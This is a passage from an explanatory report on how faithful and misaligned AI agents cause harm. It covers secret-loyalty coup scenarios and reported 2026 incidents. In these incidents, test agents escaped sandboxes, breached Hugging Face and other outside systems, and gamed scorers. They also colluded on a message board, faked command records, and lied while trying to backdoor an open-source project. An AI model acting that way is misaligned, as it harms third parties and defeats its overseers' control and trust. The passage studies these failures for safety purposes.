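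People do not decide on some limits until someone asks about them. The owner of the ticket company may never have heard of the helpline, so there would be no opinion for the agent to infer. The wording of an instruction can also remove limits that would otherwise apply. Most people who say "at any cost" are exaggerating, but they still want the listener to go further than usual. An agent that understands language very well might correctly infer that this owner cares about ticket sales and very little else.

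Small errors also add up in long tasks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions while its operator is away, and each time has a 99.9 per cent chance of correctly guessing what the operator would allow. If the errors are independent, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing the task without a wrong guess. Most mistakes will be harmless, and a careful agent can ask when it is unsure. But an agent that asks too often is of little use to an operator who wants to leave it unattended, so operators have a reason to discourage questions.

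### What intent alignment leaves out

Suppose developers solve these problems and their agents are intent-aligned. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described such an AI on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "trying to do what you want it to do".

The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do. An assistant who brings his boss coffee because he wrongly believes she likes it is aligned in this sense. Telling him that she prefers tea would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. Intent alignment makes harm from careless instructions less likely because it gives the agent a reason to look for the operator's real wishes and to accept correction. The agent can still cause harm if it misunderstands those wishes or fails to foresee a side effect.

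Christiano deliberately chose a narrow definition to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. Critics of the definition worry that whatever it leaves out will seem less urgent. It leaves out a great deal, because it doesn't require the operator to want something good. AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, also argues that perfect alignment with designers' intent would not be enough to make AI good for the world.

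It matters who "you" is, because a particular company or person gives an agent its instructions. Christiano's example in the same conversation, an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity as a whole, makes alignment sound like a benefit to everyone. But *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to concentrate on aligning AI with a single operator.

### When outsiders pay

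An operator with a perfectly ordinary aim can get what he wants at other people's expense. Let *B* be the benefit of some action to the operator, *H* the harm it does to outsiders, and *w* the weight that the operator gives to that harm. The operator wants the action whenever

*B* > *wH*.

If taking the helpline's computing power earns the ticket company £20,000 and does harm equivalent to £200,000, an owner who gives that harm a weight (*w*) below 0.1 will want the agent to take it. An intent-aligned agent in effect adopts its operator's *w*. A malicious person has a negative *w*, because they count harm to others as a benefit, but the helpline can lose its computing power without any malice. An owner who has never thought about the callers has a *w* of zero, and so will an agent that serves this owner's wishes exactly.

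An agent need not avoid every action that leaves outsiders worse off. If the ticket company's website works well, a rival may lose customers, and few people would call that an injury. The helpline has a stronger complaint because it paid for its computers and the agent has no right to them. Businesses legitimately harm their competitors all the time, so an agent needs some grasp of this difference as well as an estimate of the harm.

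Laws and contracts can deter a callous operator, much as penalties can deter an agent, but they work less well if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly among many people. If an agent slows 100,000 strangers' computers by one per cent each, hardly any of the owners will notice, let alone find out who was responsible. An agent can also cause such harm more often than a person could, because it takes more actions in a day.

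### When the aim itself is harmful

An obedient AI is most obviously dangerous when the person it obeys wants something terrible. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that very advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that could do their jobs and always obeyed would make their cooperation unnecessary.

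Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, which pass security tests and later act for the person who built them.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most powerful systems for themselves, and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons.

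Secret loyalty shows why it matters whom an AI serves. A government that bought and operated a secretly loyal system would believe it was obedient, but the system would be faithfully serving its developer, who might be planning to overthrow that government.

The argument is about future AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, and it barely addresses how likely anyone is to try. Rivals might also have capable AI, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for hidden loyalties. The rules matter most when a leader openly gives unlawful orders, because an AI that refuses would then play the role that a reluctant soldier plays now.

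Spies and criminals already use AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

| Who gave the orders | What they wanted | Scale and result |
|---|---|---|
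| A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic links to state espionage | Information from governments, armed forces and drone makers, mostly concerning Ukraine | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data to sell or hold to ransom | Data from about 200 organisations stolen through one software provider, with agents doing nearly all the work |
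| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Government information and undiscovered flaws in security products | About 50 organisations targeted, and several new flaws found by a program that kept running while its owners were away |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | Data on European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records stolen, including people's political opinions |

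None of these operators needed a superintelligence or a rogue AI, and most did not have a large staff. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns of this kind would have required many skilled people. This supports part of the argument about coups, since the agents did work that would otherwise have required human accomplices, though stealing data is very different from governing a country.

This evidence has limits, because Anthropic sells the model that the hackers used and nobody outside the company can check most of its account. Anthropic could report only on operations it had caught, and it chose the most notable ones, so the cases do not show what misuse usually looks like. It is also hard to know how much the same people would have achieved without AI. Some results are only the hackers' own claims, such as a boast that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy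 company's customers. Some attempts also failed, and one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model without success.

Anthropic forbids these uses, so the agents were obeying their operators against their developer's wishes. Making the agents more obedient to their operators would have made matters worse. The agents needed limits that an operator could not remove. Gabriel similarly suggests that AI may need to respect people's basic rights as well as follow instructions.

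### Is this only misuse under a new name?

Criminals have long used telephones and lorries, and we don't consider these tools dangerous just because they do what their users want. A sceptic could therefore say that harm from a faithful AI is ordinary misuse, which the police and courts already know how to handle. This is largely right for the hackers in Anthropic's report. Their actions were already crimes, and the company responded in familiar ways, by closing accounts and passing information to the authorities.

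But an AI, unlike a lorry, can take the place of a criminal's accomplices, any of whom might have refused to help or gone to the police. The word "misuse" also fits badly when the operator has no harmful aim. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory isn't misusing anything, and the ticket seller only wants to sell tickets.

An agent also differs from an ordinary tool in that its operator may choose only the goal, not the harmful act. Anthropic describes criminals who tell an AI to get data from a broad set of targets and let it work out how. These criminals often don't understand the systems the AI enters, but they do intend the theft. An honest operator who sets an equally broad goal might get a break-in that he neither ordered nor expected. Morris's conviction rested on his intention to enter other people's computers. If an agent decides on its own to enter one, a prosecutor may be unable to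 find anyone who had that intention, even though the computer's owner has suffered the same intrusion.

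## What have AI agents done to real internet-connected systems?

By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into computers at several companies and failed to break into others, including some belonging to two governments. Most of the agents were being tested by developers or outside evaluators, who had given them difficult problems, often with some safeguards switched off. The agents looked for help in systems unrelated to the tests.

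### April to June

The earliest of these break-ins involved Anthropic's models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes tests going back to April in which set-up mistakes let agents reach the real internet. Three models entered the systems of three organisations, and a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. This is Anthropic's own account, which it disclosed on 30 July.

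OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the first sign of trouble to 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had set an impossible task by mistake. The agent tried to get online through an internal software store, which supplied agents with approved programs so that they would not need the internet. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began adding their own.

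By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using these notes. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time. Also on 26 May, agents with a different route to the internet found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They used the tokens to create a page on the platform and set up a small relay for web traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July break-in.

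Agents also probed government websites. On 28 May and 9 June, agents apparently looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 13 of these requests as crude hacking attempts, all of which seem to have failed. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including another crude attempt that failed. They were probably answering a question from a Google benchmark for web research. The question, which didn't call for hacking, asked which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment.

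The agents also used aggressive methods on sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states, sometimes breaking the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in which agents obtained non-public information, and the Department of Education reported no effect on its services.

More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai". OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The source of the Canadian attempts remains unconfirmed. They resemble activity that Cable and colleagues attribute to OpenAI, but the researchers can't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI on that basis.

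### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case began with a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used in that way, which their designers had not realised. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities.

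| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software store | OpenAI staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Used the store so heavily that it stopped working | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and told the store's developer |
| 7–9 July | Set up a new message board and got online through a different flaw | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
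| 10 July | Found working logins for Hugging Face accounts and shared them | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Remained active inside OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to more of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, stopped the test and discovered that its agents were responsible |

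OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, these were all copies of two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and had never planned to release.

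The agents were supposed to work alone. The first message on the board was a request for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined, and some soon began assigning work to others. They worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. Much of their later work, including the attack, was meant to get round this check. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have submitted the flags without that work.

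Once inside Hugging Face, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, and copied four private code repositories, some private datasets and logins for other internal services. They also changed a private copy of Hugging Face's source code and proposed adding the change to the main version, but the change never reached the live software. Along the way, they took over an application and used it as a base. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left the application open to the internet. Modal says that its own platform was not breached.

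On the scale of control set out at the start, the agents could administer some of Hugging Face's systems but could not keep control of them against the owner's wishes. They lasted longer inside OpenAI's systems. They lost the software store on 5 July but had regained administrator access by 13 July. On 19 July, a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to get in again. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch.

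OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked the platform to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in (see also Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company overlooked or did not act on. The alert of 27 June was probably its best chance to find out sooner, because the staff who investigated it learned that agents were using the store as a message board. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the alert's significance.

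The main facts are well supported because they come from the victim and outsiders as well as OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs and from records on the machine the agents used as a base. *Dead drops in public* (SC Media, 2026), by a security company that had been monitoring the platform, describes 510 files recovered from public pages where the agents had stored their tools and stolen data.

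The evidence about what the agents were trying to do is weaker. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The transcripts are not fully trustworthy either, since at least 96 of them show agents faking the record of a command. The fakes they found were small trials, but better fakes would have been harder to find. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas in the companies' accounts the agents were after the answers. Neither version suggests that the agents wanted to do damage. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

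### The British tests

Less than a week after OpenAI traced the attack, agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* explains that the agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could look for tools, and had switched off the safeguards against hacking. Agents took a total of 19 actions against outside targets in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

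In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with its exercise and mistakenly settled on two software developers who had nothing to do with it. One of their projects shared a word with the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source program because it wrongly believed that an automatic update would carry the code into the simulated network. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The project's maintainer rejected the code. If he had accepted it, anyone who later installed the program could have been infected.

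AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm, though some actions had limited effects on real systems. One agent left login details on a public site, and agents in later runs found and used them.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to a few connected attempts by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate breaches, and the number of affected runs is a better measure. Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or about 8 per cent. That rate comes from one exercise with open internet access and no safeguards against hacking, so it can't be applied to an agent doing an everyday task such as booking a hotel. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* notes that AISI has no clear indication that the same thing would happen outside tests. The institute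 also could not tell whether the agents knew that their targets were real.

That uncertainty matters in another case OpenAI disclosed at about the same time. Irregular, a security company, was testing OpenAI's models in a simulated environment and had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. GPT-5.6 Sol used a basic security flaw to break into a real website. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model mistook the website for part of the simulation.

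### October and November

Careless testing continued after these incidents. In October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrator logins and private test records.

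Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that 487 messages arrived in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' transcripts, and warned Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue with a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the original. Epoch AI consented to further tests from 26 October, so the agents' later visits were not intrusions in the same sense. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

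Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) confirms that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this. If the identification is right, the case matters because the safeguards built into Google's service were switched on, whereas in the OpenAI and AISI tests, normal safeguards might have prevented the attacks. However, Trajectory Labs designed its task to provoke misconduct, so the result is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

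A few days later, an AI tool succeeded in taking personal data. A security researcher was testing ARTEX, which searches for security flaws, when it left its test environment and entered the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. The tool took customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff. On 30 October, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system, but the tool had already finished downloading.

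The researcher then came forward. WorkOS and an independent investigator checked his technical evidence and confirmed that his tool was responsible. It is harder to check his statements that the incident was an accident and that he deleted the data without sharing it. Nobody has published an explanation of how the tool got out, so it is unclear whether it overcame a barrier or found a gap.

Other autonomous attacks that autumn were different because people ordered them. In late October and early November, an agent attacked the AI company Perplexity to find logins that would give its operator access to expensive AI models. It sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and kept trying for two weeks without getting in. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) adds that the same operation reportedly obtained logins from two unnamed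 companies.

In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used agents to find flaws and attack French websites with no human involvement, which it believes was a first (Інше ТВ, *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку*, 2026). Security expert David Kennedy told CNN that agents had stolen a company's data and locked all its files within 14 minutes. He did not name the company, and Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified his account. These attacks are evidence of what agents can do on real networks, but they don't show that agents attack without orders.

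### Who noticed, and how late

Operators were often not the first to find out what their agents had done.

| Case | First known intrusion or attempt | Who noticed first | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | Outside researchers | About four months until they published |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Outside researchers | 100 days until they told the department |
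| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Two days until it cut the agents off |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July at the earliest | A bystander, who warned about the malicious code | Up to three days until AISI stopped the agents |
| Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI | Less than a day |
| WorkOS | 25 October | A WorkOS employee | Five days |

The published accounts do not show that any operator in the table noticed its agents' actions before a target or an outsider did. AISI's monitoring caught its agents, but only after a bystander had publicly warned about the malicious code. The government cases came to light because the agents had fetched pages through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. The archive kept a record that would not exist if the agents had contacted the websites directly, and researchers could read it months later without help from the agents' operator.

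Many of the agents were also conspicuous. They overloaded OpenAI's software store, put a heavy load on WorkOS and sent a flood of requests to the Department of Education. An agent that logged in once with a stolen password and copied a single file would be much harder to notice. The number of undetected cases is therefore unknown, and the known cases probably overrepresent conspicuous agents.

Even known cases become public slowly. Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue agents, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median delay from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12 per cent gave the exact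 model and version. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether one model is worse than another or whether a later version has fixed the problem.

It is just as hard to find out how often agents stay within their scope, because those that do rarely make the news. Nobody has published the total number of runs, so the fifty-nine incidents can't be converted into a rate. Even in the Hugging Face case, the rate depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. But among the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. If most of the other agents never found the board, the low figure doesn't show that they would have stayed out of the attack.

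### The outages of 12 to 17 November

After months of such reports, some people suspected AI when several important American systems failed within a week. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the country, and airlines cancelled about 12,000. JPMorgan Chase's online banking failed on 16 November. On 17 November, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency's internal communications network had major outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

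The theory that AI caused the outages got most of its publicity from a television interview with Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, on 16 November. It came from his unnamed contact in the technology industry, although the headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) makes it sound like an official finding. The contact thought that AI programs that write and repair code might be making changes faster than older systems could handle. Mullin said the idea made sense to him, but as IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) points out, he did not identify any such program or show that one had caused an outage. He also said in the interview that he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not a cyberattack, and that the government's cybersecurity agency considered them unrelated.

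The organisations themselves gave more specific explanations:

- Microsoft blamed a software defect that it had introduced in July. The defect did no visible harm until a routine change sent extra traffic through servers that were already short of capacity. As some servers failed, their traffic moved to the rest, and more than 80 per cent eventually stopped responding.
- The FAA blamed excessive traffic on its ageing communications network, where a contractor had been installing a new router. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".
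- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug that delayed transactions.

IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) notes that Microsoft also ruled out AI agents, but that its findings and the FAA's were preliminary. The FAA had not yet identified the faulty equipment. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* describes the three failures as unrelated.

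T.J. Marlin, who runs the technology company Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected that the outages had a shared cause, such as a common supplier or AI. But how improbable a coincidence is depends on how often large systems fail in an ordinary week, and journalists look harder for other failures once flights have stopped across a whole country. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, thought a common cause was very unlikely but could not rule it out. No one has reported evidence that an AI agent caused any of the outages.

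Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI played a less direct role, by finding security flaws so quickly that companies and government agencies have to repair huge numbers of systems at once, which puts them under great strain. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations repairing and upgrading old systems, though he did not blame AI. Warner's explanation could fit the FAA's new router better than Microsoft's defect, which dated from July, but nobody has shown that a flaw found by AI prompted the FAA's upgrade.

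## Were those agents obeying, misaligned or badly contained?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but researchers disagree about what kind of failure it was. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blames negligence and denies that a super-capable AI went rogue. A third reading is that the agents pursued a high score by means their creators did not want, which would be misalignment without malice. OpenAI itself refers to "misaligned behavior" but stresses that the circumstances were rare.

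### Trained to do it, but not told to

An agent can do what its training rewarded without doing what its creators want. An owner who gives a dog chicken whenever it barks at dinner is training it to bark, even if the owner hates the noise.

Something similar happened in OpenAI's training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the computer, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI found that both cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack.

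Misra also says that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and OpenAI's findings broadly support him. The company trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it believes that this led some agents to communicate through channels they had not been given. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

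Misra therefore seems to be right about where the conduct came from, but this explains the misalignment rather than ruling it out. The agents were not obeying their instructions, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method.

Some agents obeyed other agents. After they found the message board, they received requests and assignments that they may have treated as instructions. One agent that had promised to take part in a risky experiment reasoned, "We should obey collective," although nobody at OpenAI had given the collective any authority.

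### What negligence explains

Plenty of evidence supports Guerrero-Saade's charge. OpenAI gave many of its agents the same login for the internal software store. On 19 July, agents took over one of its machines through an already publicly known flaw. The company also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but had used it mainly on internal coding work rather than research. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

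On the other hand, agents got through the software store by using previously unknown flaws, which even a careful company can miss. A careful company would still have put other barriers behind the store, which is one of the lessons OpenAI draws. Misra thinks the agents followed their training, but also that the security was poor and no security engineer would have let the system run.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. A well-behaved agent would not have tried to leave even a leaky sandbox, and a secure sandbox would have stopped any agent that did try. The risk of escape therefore depends on both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, and any agent that escapes tells the others how it got out. If 50 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one escapes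 is about 40 per cent. Training that cut the number of attempts to 10 would lower that chance to about 10 per cent without any change to the sandbox.

The readings conflict only if one is treated as the full explanation. If negligence were the only problem, the agents' conduct would need no correction, which is hard to accept when they knew they were breaking the rules. Blaming only misalignment understates OpenAI's responsibility.

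### What were the agents after?

In its first account of the break-in, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The phrase refers to a solution, but people often take it to mean that the models were fixated on their score. Wijk and colleagues came to a different view of what the agents wanted. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, and an agent could have several reasons for joining.

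| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

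An AI model labelled about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. The two leading motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution, a clue to the scoring, or both.

The difference matters because a pupil who steals the answers to an exam still hands in correct answers, while one who breaks into the school to learn how the exam is marked, so that a fake solution will pass, is no longer trying to answer it correctly. Most of the July agents were closer to the second pupil. They had a universal way to cheat within four hours but lacked a way to make the cheating look legitimate. Many also had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks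 that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Selfish pursuit of points does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the hidden flag too early and so had little to lose. But at least one agreed, under pressure, to end its run with a very large budget unspent. Another agent put its own score first and removed a risky experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

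A few agents also held back. One refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers but, as far as the investigators know, did not. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. Such restraint was rare and often inconsistent, but it would be strange in agents that wanted to cause damage.

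### How far can anyone trust an agent's reasoning?

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes for itself as it works through a problem. This text may not include the real cause of an action. Someone who takes the same route to work every day out of habit can usually still give a sensible reason for it. An agent that has learned to try to get past every access restriction might likewise write a plausible reason for trying to get past a particular one.

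Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. If they punish a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which makes the July records more useful than they might have been. The agents wrote openly about breaking the rules and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. An admission like this is more credible than an innocent explanation, because the agent had no obvious reason to invent it.

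Another weakness is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators caught this mistake but expect they missed others.

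The records are therefore good evidence that many agents knew they were acting outside their scope. They are weaker evidence about which motive came first, and very weak evidence that no agent had a motive it did not write down.

### Two controlled tests

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model received conflicting coding jobs on a shared computer. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model tested, and each run lasted four hours.

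With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and planted increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware, some of it disguised as a rival's work. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, and in many of the successful runs agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even the more capable Mythos models often locked their rivals out before reaching a truce.

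All three agents were trying to follow their instructions, and the trouble began because those instructions conflicted. This supports the idea that obedience alone can cause harm. But their operators gave them only the goals, and the agents chose sabotage themselves. An employee whose colleague kept undoing their work would normally speak to the colleague or a manager before resorting to sabotage. Weak containment explains little, because the agents fought inside the environment that Anthropic had given them.

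The UK's AI Security Institute tested something closer to the July attack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that detect and block hacking, switched off. A *supply-chain attack* means tampering with software that other people will install. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the agent completed one against targets outside its scope, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

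Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but the difference could reflect ability rather than willingness, because the test counted only completed attacks. Both models could have tried in 30 per cent of runs, with Astra succeeding almost every time and Sol about one time in five. The rates are also a poor guide to the products that customers use, where the classifiers are normally on. But they do weaken the view that negligence is the whole explanation, because the agents attacked even though the simulation had no real barrier for anyone to neglect.

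### What would tell the readings apart?

METR has called for investigations that go further than its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Three simpler observations would also help to show whether the agents were obeying, misaligned or badly contained.

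If the agents only lacked clear instructions, a clear prohibition should stop the conduct. In July it did not, at least for the rule about which flaw to use. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. These are the company's own preliminary results, and they don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. If the original rate were 10 per cent, a hundredfold reduction would still leave the model compromising out-of-scope systems in one run in 1,000.

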